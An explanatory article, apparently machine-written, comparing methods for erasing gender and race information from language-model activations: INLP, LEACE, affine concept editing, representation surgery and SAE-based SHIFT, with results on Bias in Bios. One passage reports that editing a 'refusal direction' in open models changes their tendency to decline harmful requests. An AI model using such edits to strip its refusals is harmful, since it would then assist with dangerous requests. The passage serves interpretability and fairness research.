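# Removing gender and race information from language models: sparse dictionary latents compared with linear concept erasure and probe directions

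## Gender and race in model activations, and three meanings of removing them

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output. Those numbers contain information about the people in the text, including their gender and, less clearly, their race. Systems built on these numbers can misuse that information. For example, a classifier that sorts job applicants may rely on gender because gender was correlated with job in its training data.

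Researchers mainly use two methods to remove gender or race information from a model's activations. The first uses examples labelled by gender or race to compute the direction along which the groups' activations differ. It then removes the component along that direction from the activations for every text, or sets it to a fixed value. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the activations into thousands of smaller components without using labels. A person or a program then looks for the components that respond to gender or race and switches them off. The two methods are hard to compare, partly because people who report that they have "removed gender" can mean quite different things.

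### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes one vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Many studies need a single vector for a whole text, so they either average the activations over all tokens or use the activation at a special token, such as the marker BERT places at the start of its input.

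Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what information an activation contains. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·x + c, and predicts one group when the result is positive and the other when it is negative. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model.

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained such probes on eleven families of models. The probes identified binary gender in professional biographies almost without error, with an area under the precision-recall curve (where 1.0 is perfect) of 0.97 for one family and 1.00 for the other ten. Results for other attributes were weaker. For African-American English in tweets, the probes scored above 0.9 on four families but no better than guessing on OpenAI's embedding models,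 and for many models the training never converged. For groups mentioned or targeted in hate-speech datasets, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.60, which Schröder and colleagues suspect is partly due to inconsistent labels. A small neural network did no better overall than the linear probe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation apart instead. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, slightly expanded:

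x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₙ(x)·vₙ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, b is a constant bias, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to capture. The dictionary consists of latents, which many papers call "features". Latent i has a fixed unit-length direction vᵢ, called its decoder direction, and a strength fᵢ(x) that depends on the text. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries. Their training objective penalises the size of the error and the total strength of the latents. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given text.

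Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name. One such latent promotes female-associated language in biographies of women. Switching it off means setting its strength to zero, which subtracts fᵢ(x)·vᵢ from the activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

"Everything else" includes the error term ε, which accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in these SAEs. Removing latents leaves ε unchanged, so any gender information in it remains. Deleting ε as well can harm the model's other abilities. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, the model did much worse on a grammar task.

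### Bias in Bios

Much of the evidence on gender comes from a single dataset. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it for *Bias in Bios* by searching sixteen web crawls for English lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 28 common occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens long. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation.

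The gender labels come from pronouns. People often write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so the paper treats "she" or "he" as a likely self-description. It also warns that a binary label erases people who don't fit it.

To quantify bias, they used the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons it is

gap = P(predicted surgeon | female surgeon) − P(predicted surgeon | male surgeon)

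A simple classifier based only on which words occur in a text recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 points (women minus men). Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier got right, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen an even smaller share of women. Across occupations, the gap rose with the share of women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier tested.

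De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting first names, pronouns and titles. The gaps shrank with almost no loss of accuracy, but their correlation with the share of women in each occupation stayed above 0.7. Classifiers could also still identify gender 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50%. Words such as "husband" and "mother" helped them do so.

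The dataset's popularity is easy to understand. Every biography has both a task label and a gender label, the texts are real, the task resembles something recruiters do, and the simple fix leaves room for better methods. However, studies use different copies of the dataset, which may explain small differences between published results. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that the full original is no longer public and uses a later version of 399,423 biographies. It describes this version as about 98% of the original, which doesn't match the count in the 2019 paper.

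### The ambiguous set and the balanced set

Marks and colleagues turned the dataset into a worst-case test by keeping only two occupations. Their ambiguous set, used for training, contains only male professors and female nurses, so its labels fit the rule "professor or nurse" and the rule "man or woman" equally well. Their balanced set, used for testing, has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the two rules give different labels for female professors and male nurses.

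This is a good deal harsher than the original data. Counts in Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, put women at about 91% of nurses but 45% of professors. (Their table has it the other way round, with 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones. The column headings must have been swapped, since only the swapped reading agrees with the 14.6% of surgeons who are women.)

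After training on the ambiguous set, a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, got the profession right for 61.9% of the balanced set, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

The 61.9% average doesn't show that split, so Marks and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which was 24.4% here. A classifier trained on the balanced set reached 93.0% on average and 91.9% on its worst group, and its output matched gender 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Those figures are a rough upper limit on how well a debiasing method could do.

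### How studies label race

Labels for race are less direct. DIAL, a common dataset, contains 176,000 tweets, each labelled as happy or sad and as African-American English or Standard American English. Papers often call the second label "race", but it describes a way of writing, and many people don't write in the dialect associated with their race. Saillenfest and Lemberger predicted this label from a sentiment model's activations with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

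Studies of language models' decisions usually signal race through names. They follow a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this design to language models, with 24,024 paired job postings per model for race and 48,048 for gender. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also ran a version without names, in which the only hint of race was membership in an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory.

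Names and colleges can also indicate traits such as class, region and prestige. Any of these may explain why a model's output differs between two names, so a method that removes the difference may have removed more than race information.

Most of this work also treats race as Black or White and gender as male or female. Karvonen and Marks list this among their limitations, and Schröder and colleagues complain that too many fairness papers test only binary gender. Schröder and colleagues' results suggest that binary gender in biographies is about the easiest case, so success on it is weak evidence of success in other cases.

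### Information, reliance and outcome

Removing gender from a model can mean that nobody can predict gender from the activations any more (information), that a particular classifier no longer uses gender (reliance), or that decisions stay the same when a woman's name replaces a man's (outcomes). Papers often establish one of these and present it as another.

One can check the information claim by training a new probe after the removal and comparing its accuracy or loss with that of the best constant guess. On biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger report 53.5% accuracy for that guess and 99.4% for a small neural network before any removal.

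Whether a probe can still detect gender or race after removal depends on the type of probe. The best-known guarantee, linear guardedness, covers only linear predictors, so a neural network may still succeed where every linear probe fails. The result also depends on which people are grouped together in the test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes chest radiograph embeddings that passed a check over all patients but still revealed treatment history among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a method could hide gender across a whole dataset of biographies while a probe could still tell male nurses from female ones.

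Reliance on gender is a property of a particular classifier, so it can't be determined from the activations alone. The natural measure is accuracy on a balanced set, reported with worst-group accuracy for the reason given above. When all 28 occupations are included, researchers more often use the gap in true-positive rates between genders. All of these measures require gender labels for the test data, even if the debiasing method didn't use them.

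The measure for outcomes is the difference in decision rates between inputs that differ only in how they signal gender or race. Karvonen and Marks found differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates once they added realistic details about the employer to the prompt. Their stated goal is to neutralise the effect on decisions without erasing every concept of race or gender from the model.

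A difference in rates measures only the net effect, though. If a woman's name helps on half of the résumés and hurts on the other half, the rates can be equal even though many individual decisions change. Counting the changed decisions avoids this problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles in their biographies and deleted the first names, and between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They caution that the test shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other pronouns, but a person of the other gender might well have written a different biography.

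Some papers report demographic parity, which compares how often a system makes each prediction for men and for women across the whole population. It differs from the swap test because the men and women it compares are different people with different jobs. A perfect occupation classifier would fail demographic parity on Bias in Bios, since far more women than men are nurses.

Removal is complete when no predictor of any kind can recover gender from an activation. A classifier that sees only that activation then cannot favour one gender overall, but it must also lose accuracy wherever gender and occupation are correlated. Saillenfest and Lemberger came close to complete removal on biographies. Accuracy at predicting gender fell to 54.1%, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. Part of the loss in occupation accuracy occurred because this version of their method keeps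 only 50 dimensions of each activation. A classifier that favours neither gender does not show that the information was removed, because it can ignore gender while the activations still hold all of it.

### Meeting one goal and missing another

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) produced this situation in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Bias in Bios after discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the gender gap in true-positive rate and the share of women. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32, which looks like a success.

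They then measured how much gender information could still be extracted from the activations, using how many times more compactly the gender labels can be written down when the activations help predict them. A higher figure means more extractable gender information. The figure fell only slightly, from 4.12 to 3.57, whereas deleting names and gendered words from the training data brought it down to 1.70.

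Finally, they froze the rest of the model and retrained only its last layer, the classifier, on the original unbalanced data. The bias measure went back up to 0.70. Almost all of the improvement had been in the last layer, so anyone who reused the "debiased" model for a new task could have brought the bias back without noticing. In a variant of the experiment, they trained only the classifier on balanced data and left RoBERTa and its activations unchanged. The bias measure was then 0.15.

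A model's activations can also differ between groups when its outcomes are equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was Black- or White-associated. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. Adding 5 to 40 times that difference back in at certain middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction. This is evidence that the information can sway decisions when strongly amplified, but it doesn't show that it sways ordinary ones.

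Sometimes the information seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of 169 demographic groups. At some places inside the model, differences between the groups' activations correlated with differences between their real answers, with correlations up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt shifted the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

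The link is sometimes stronger. For each occupation, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measures how closely the gender component of a first name's activation tracks the model's predictions, and how biased those predictions are. The rank correlation between the two measures across occupations was 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. A probe result is therefore some evidence about behaviour, but a poor substitute for measuring it.

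Trying to remove gender information can increase a classifier's bias. Prost and colleagues trained an occupation classifier on word vectors debiased with an established method, which removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words like "she". The average true-positive-rate gap rose from 0.091 to 0.119, and gender became slightly easier to predict from the classifier's internal representation (88% accuracy, up from 86%). They explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that the faint gender components of these words had acted as noise, so removing them made the signal from the pronouns clearer. When they instead removed the gender component from every word and gave paired words such as "he" and "she" the same vector, the gap fell to 0.069.

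## Removing a labelled attribute with linear methods

The word-vector debiasing that backfired for Prost and colleagues treated some words differently from others. Newer linear methods apply the same formula, r(x) = Ax + b, to every activation x, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. Once fitted to labelled examples, most of these methods can be applied to new text without information about whom it describes. They differ in which direction they remove and what they put in its place.

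A toy case makes the differences visible. Take four people whose activations have only two entries. The first entry is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. The second is the first entry plus a gender term, +1 for women and −1 for men. This gives (1, 2) for a female nurse, (1, 0) for a male nurse, (−1, 0) for a female professor and (−1, −2) for a male professor. Gender and occupation are independent here. (The numbers come from an example by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, who don't attach them to people.)

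### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start from a linear probe. Its output w·x + c depends on the activation only through w·x, so removing the component along w disables it:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Now w·x′ is zero for every text, so the probe makes the same prediction for all of them. The vectors x for which w·x = 0 form the nullspace of w, and the formula moves each activation to the nearest point in it.

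A new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still predict gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step, each time training a new probe on the edited activations and projecting out its direction. In principle it stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger group, but Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance. They then retrain the last layer of the occupation classifier on the projected activations, since the old weights may rely on the removed directions.

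In the toy case, the best probe subtracts the first entry from the second, which gives the gender term exactly, so w = (−1, 1). Projecting it out moves the female nurse to (1.5, 1.5), the male nurse to (0.5, 0.5), the female professor to (−0.5, −0.5) and the male professor to (−1.5, −1.5). Women still have higher values than men on average, and a well-placed threshold still classifies the gender of three of the four correctly. A second round removes the only direction left and sends everyone to (0, 0), which erases occupation along with gender.

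Real activations have more dimensions, but each round of INLP still removes some of them. With a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension, because each new probe direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on BERT's 768-dimensional activations for biographies. With more categories, each round removes more dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech categories, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a probe still beat guessing, while their own method removed 17 dimensions.

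Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds partly because they trained each round's probe only on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation. This pushes the method towards hiding gender within every occupation, which is harder than hiding it overall.

Learning the directions from labels worked better than choosing them by hand. A linear classifier could at first distinguish male- from female-associated word vectors with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP cut its accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "he" minus "she", cut it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, but later work overturned this conclusion.

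### One direction instead of hundreds

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses probe weights to predict gender as accurately as possible, and the other chooses a projection that removes at most k directions to make that prediction as inaccurate as possible. Projections are hard to optimise over because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE, allows these averages, alternates gradient steps for the two players, and in practice ends close to a true projection. On BERT's activations for biographies, removing one R-LACE direction left a linear probe no better than guessing, whereas INLP needed about 100 rounds to do the same.

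The paper also uses linear regression to show where INLP goes wrong. INLP removes the weights of the best predictor, but the direction that must be removed is the covariance between the activations and the label, which is generally a different vector. Many directions can predict gender to some extent, but they don't all have to be removed.

For a binary attribute, the covariance points along the mean-difference direction, so one projection along that direction is enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested this on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbourhoods of other words less. However, INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

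### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues define the goal exactly. Activations linearly guard gender if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that most probes minimise in training.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to two simpler ones:

- The average activation is the same for every group.
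- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

If the label z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and p is the share of women, then the covariance of entry i with z is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' averages for that entry. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

If women and men have the same average activation, no linear predictor of gender can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output over all women equals its output at the women's average activation, and the same holds for men. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's output with their group's average output never increases the expected loss. When the average activations are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same output, which is a constant guess. If the average activations differ, starting from the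 best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy, even for linear probes, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a probe's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four women and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four men. Both averages are zero, so these scores linearly guard gender, yet the rule "positive means woman" is right for six of the eight people. A probe trained with cross-entropy would give this score no weight, but a well-chosen threshold can still predict gender from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about measures of ranking. Erasure also makes the group averages equal only on the examples used for fitting, so on new text they will differ by at least some sampling error.

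### LEACE

Any matrix A that sends the mean-difference direction to zero achieves linear guardedness. The zero matrix does too, and destroys everything else. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) picks, from all the affine formulas that work, the one with the smallest average squared distance between old and new activations. Belrose and colleagues derive it in closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

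The symbols mean the following.

- E[x] is the average activation over the fitting examples.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. After multiplication by W, the entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
- P is the perpendicular projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations correlate with the label. For a binary attribute there is one such direction, Wd, where d is the women's average activation minus the men's.
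- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening. It works like an ordinary inverse but also copes with directions in which the activations never vary.

Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with gender, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x.

Whitening matters because the entries of an activation are correlated with one another. In the toy case, the second entry contains all the gender information, along with some occupation information that the first entry duplicates. A perpendicular projection along the mean difference sets the second entry to zero and discards both. In whitened coordinates, directions are perpendicular exactly when they are uncorrelated, so the projection removes what correlates with gender and leaves the rest. The second entry then equals the first, which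 is the best reconstruction possible without using gender.

| | Original | INLP, 1 round | INLP, 2 rounds | Perpendicular projection along d | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Female professor | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Male professor | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
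| Linearly guards gender | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Average squared change | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For a binary attribute and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − E[x]) / w·d] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

Here w is proportional to the weight vector of a linear probe fitted by least squares. LEACE thus measures gender with the probe's weights and subtracts it along the mean difference. INLP uses the probe's weights for both measuring and subtracting, and the perpendicular projection uses the mean difference for both.

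Linear guardedness determines which direction an edit must remove, but not which subspace the edited points must lie in. LEACE uses the subspace that makes the edit smallest, so its projection is generally not perpendicular. Earlier papers assumed that a perpendicular projection would do the least damage because it moves a point to the nearest place in a given subspace. LEACE's edit is also the smallest under every other squared distance that comes from an inner product, so nobody has to decide how to weight the entries.

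"Smallest change" refers to the average distance between activations, though, not to the model's behaviour or any particular task. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates how removing one direction affects another that overlaps with it. If the cosine between them is ρ, a perpendicular projection that removes one shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 80% at ρ = 0.6. A slanted projection can preserve the second direction exactly, but only by stretching some other direction by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. LEACE doesn't take into account which other directions a user cares about. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a variant called SPLINCE keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, such as occupation.

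### Probe weights and mean differences

So far the edited activations have gone straight to a classifier. Researchers also edit activations partway through a language model's computation and run the later layers on the result. They usually edit along a single direction, and the two obvious choices are a probe's weight vector and the mean difference. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for intervening on language models, includes both and describes the mean difference as surprisingly effective for controlling activations and erasing linear information.

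The mean difference describes how activations change on average from one group to the other, while the probe's weights describe how to combine the entries of an activation to tell the groups apart. For linear discriminant analysis, a standard probe, the weights are the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). The two vectors therefore point the same way only in special cases, such as when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance within groups.

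In the toy case the mean difference is (0, 2) and the probe's weights are (−1, 1). The probe gives the first entry, occupation, a negative weight even though occupation and gender are unrelated, because subtracting it cancels the occupation part of the second entry. This helps the probe predict gender, but it makes removing the probe's direction harmful. An occupation classifier that uses only the first entry scores both nurses at 1 before INLP. After one round it scores the female nurse at 1.5 and the male nurse at 0.5, so INLP has introduced a gender bias that the classifier did not have before.

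Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a similar thing can happen even in ideal conditions for a probe. They assume that each entry of the activation concerns either gender or the task, never both, and that the gender entries alone separate the groups without error. A probe gains no accuracy by using the task entries. But common training objectives also favour a large margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the closest examples. If the closest women happen to be nurses and the closest men professors, tilting the boundary towards occupation increases the margin. The trained probe will therefore give occupation some weight, and projecting out its direction will mix gender and occupation.

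Their experiments start with classifiers trained only on examples with one value of the unwanted attribute, so that the classifiers make no use of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged, but repeated rounds of INLP made it much less accurate. When the attribute was correlated with the task, the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences fell to chance. Two tweet classifiers, one with gender as the attribute and one with race, fell below 60% accuracy.

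Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic text where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the unwanted attribute in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. These experiments may overstate the damage for someone who follows the INLP recipe, because they kept the classifier fixed, while the recipe retrains the last layer.

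EleutherAI, the research group where LEACE originated, also shows that editing along the mean difference is optimal in the worst case when nobody knows how the later layers use gender. The intuition follows from the guardedness proof. Any linear readout that predicts gender better than a constant must give women a higher average output than men, so moving an activation along the mean difference always shifts that readout in the expected direction. Moving it along one probe's weights may leave another readout unchanged or shift it the wrong way.

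The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the labelled groups, not just the labelled attribute. On the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, it reflects occupation as much as gender, and no formula can separate the two from those examples alone.

### Adding, zeroing and affine concept editing

There are three common ways to use a chosen direction d. The component of x along d is proj(x) = (d·x / d·d) d.

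- Adding a vector: x′ = x + αd. The same shift applies to every activation.
- Zeroing: x′ = x − proj(x). Many papers call this directional ablation.
- Affine concept editing (ACE): x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(μ) + αd, where μ is the average activation of a reference group.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced ACE in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* and pointed out that the other two methods use only some of its terms. If μ is the men's average and d is the women's average minus the men's, then α = 0 sets the component to its average for men and α = 1 sets it to its average for women. For debiasing, α = ½ is a natural choice because it sets everyone's component halfway between the two averages.

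Adding the same vector to every activation shifts both groups by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same and the information about the attribute remains. This can make a model behave more as if every text were about a woman, for example, but it doesn't stop the model from distinguishing women from men.

Zeroing removes the gap, but it assumes that zero is a neutral value. Activations are often far from the origin, and the typical level of a concept in a model is rarely "none". Suppose the men's average activation is (8, 1) and the women's is (10, 1), so d = (2, 0), and the first entry stays between 7 and 11 on ordinary text. Zeroing the component along d sets that entry to 0, well outside its normal range.

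| Edit | A woman's activation, (10.4, 3) | A man's activation, (7.7, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding −d | (8.4, 3) | (5.7, −1) |
| Zeroing | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |
| ACE with α = ½ | (9, 3) | (9, −1) |

Zeroing and ACE both set the first entry to the same value for everyone, so they hide gender from linear probes equally well. But zeroing sets it seven units below anything the later layers normally receive, while ACE sets it in the middle of the usual range. Because the later layers are not linear, this constant difference can greatly affect their output.

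Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, in ten open models. In one of them, a recurrent model called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, zeroing the refusal direction produced strings of random characters, while ACE produced fluent text. Zeroing worked in other models, including Llama 2, so the problem depends on how far a model's activations lie from the origin along the chosen direction. Researchers can check that distance in minutes by computing the activations' average component along the direction before editing.

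ACE is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to zeroing the component along the mean difference when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. ACE drops the assumption about the mean but keeps the one about covariance. If α equals the share of women in the data, ACE sets this component to its overall average, as LEACE would if whitening changed nothing.

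In preliminary tests on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that full LEACE didn't make control any more consistent and was often actively harmful. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that LEACE equalises only the averages. An activation's component along d can still vary with whatever else it correlates with, as the second entry does in the toy case, whereas ACE sets that component to the same value for every text. The result may not carry over to debiasing, because refusal is a behaviour and gender is an attribute of a person. Karvonen and Marks chose ACE for their work on hiring decisions.

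### Matching covariances as well as averages

Two groups can have the same average activation but be distributed differently around it. If activations for men's biographies vary more than those for women's along some direction, a nonlinear classifier can use the difference in spread to predict gender. Biographies of people of the same gender may also remain close together, so that a person's gender can be predicted from the nearest neighbours of their biography.

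Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, deal with this by changing one group's activations to resemble the other's. They first show that if the only requirement is equal averages, the smallest such change is a plain shift: add the mean difference to every man's activation and leave the women's alone. They then require equal covariance matrices too. The solution for a man's activation is

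x′ = A(x − μ₁) + μ₂, with A = Σ₁^(−½) (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^(−½)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the men's average and covariance matrix, and μ₂ and Σ₂ the women's. With a single entry, A is just the women's standard deviation divided by the men's, so the formula re-centres the value and rescales its spread. If both groups follow normal distributions, this is also the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other.

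Singh and colleagues prove that the method makes the average squared distance between two activations the same whether they come from the same group or from different groups. Among the 128 nearest neighbours of biographies, about 52% had the same gender as the biography, which is the rate expected by chance in that dataset. The method also reduced the true-positive-rate gap more than LEACE did on all three models they tested.

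This method requires knowing which group each new text belongs to. Singh and colleagues predict the group with a small neural network, which was right for 96.8% of biographies in their development data. Their debiasing method therefore includes a gender classifier, and the 3.2% of biographies it misclassifies get the wrong treatment. In some legal or organisational settings, inferring every applicant's gender or race may be unacceptable, even if the purpose is to ignore it.

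### Labels, layers, token positions and the number of directions

All of these methods need labelled examples for fitting, but some need more than others. For activations with 4,096 entries, a mean difference requires estimating 4,096 values. LEACE also requires the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct values, and a poor estimate of it gives a poor whitening matrix. Memory is less of a problem because a program can update the averages and covariances as it processes the examples, without storing the activations.

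Belrose and colleagues also derive a version of LEACE that changes the activations even less, but it needs labels when the edit is in use. For a binary attribute, it subtracts from each activation the average of its group and adds the overall average. It can clean a labelled dataset before training, but a deployed system will rarely have the labels.

The best layer to edit depends on how the activations are used afterwards. If a linear classifier uses the final activations, the edit belongs right before the classifier, where the guarantee applies directly. For an edit inside a running model, Marshall and colleagues inspected the results and picked a layer near the middle, since editing at a poorly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense. They edited the main stream of activations at all tokens so that nothing could bypass the edit, but later layers can still convert the remaining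 nonlinear information into linear form.

Belrose and colleagues erase the attribute at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so the edits can't all be fitted on the original model. Instead, they fit the edit at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit the edit there, and so on. In early runs, the activations at some layers grew without limit because an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. They fixed this by blending it with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase, which preserves linear guardedness.

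The LEACE paper also tests the method on part of speech, which matters far more than gender for predicting text. Erasing it with LEACE raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A method based on perpendicular projection raised it to 3.24. That method also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from whitening. Still, it suggests that differences between formulas can look small on one activation but add up over dozens of layers.

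Another problem is that a direction is often measured at one token position and applied at others. Marshall and colleagues computed theirs at the last token of the prompt and applied it to all tokens. In an experiment on toxic language, Singh and colleagues fitted their edit on the last token of complete sentences and applied it at every step of generation. They suggest this mismatch as one reason their results fell short of the best existing methods. Editing only the last token also has a drawback, because a transformer's later layers can retrieve gender information from earlier tokens.

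Linear guardedness for k groups requires removing at most k − 1 directions. Binary gender takes one, and a race label with four categories takes up to three. Hiding gender and race jointly, so that no linear probe can pick out Black women in particular, requires treating each combination as a group. With two genders and two races, this takes three directions, one more than erasing the two attributes separately. Hiding gender within each of 28 occupations takes up to 28, one for the mean difference between genders in each occupation. Removing more directions than the chosen groups require adds no linear guarantee and also removes any other information those directions contain.

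## Finding and ablating dictionary latents

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without using gender or race labels, so someone must then choose which ones to switch off. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to do this in the hard case where no labelled examples separate gender from occupation, as in the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses.

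### The SHIFT procedure

SHIFT starts with a trained classifier, its training data, and SAEs for the language model that the classifier reads.

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
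4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data with those latents still switched off.

In their test on that set, the classifier read activations from the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, averaged over tokens. Every layer had separate SAEs for its attention output, feed-forward (MLP) output and main stream, so a latent could come from several layers below the one the classifier read. The first step produced 67 latents. For each one, Marks and colleagues read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly, and looked at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 latents irrelevant, including one that makes "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept others, such as one that fires on "RN" and "nurse". In the fourth step they retrained the linear classifier but not the language model.

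The second step works only if people can understand the latents. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable various units were, from 0 to 100. The strongest latents for this task averaged 81.5, and the strongest individual neurons 36.0. An attempt to run SHIFT on neurons failed at this step because almost none of the neurons had an identifiable meaning.

### Estimating the effect of a latent

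Let m(x) be the classifier's loss on text x, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If f is a latent's activation, the effect of zeroing it is

effect = m(x with f set to 0) − m(x)

A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the latent. Computing this exactly takes an extra run of the model for every latent, and each of these SAEs has 32,768 latents. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from a gradient:

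effect ≈ −f · ∂m/∂f

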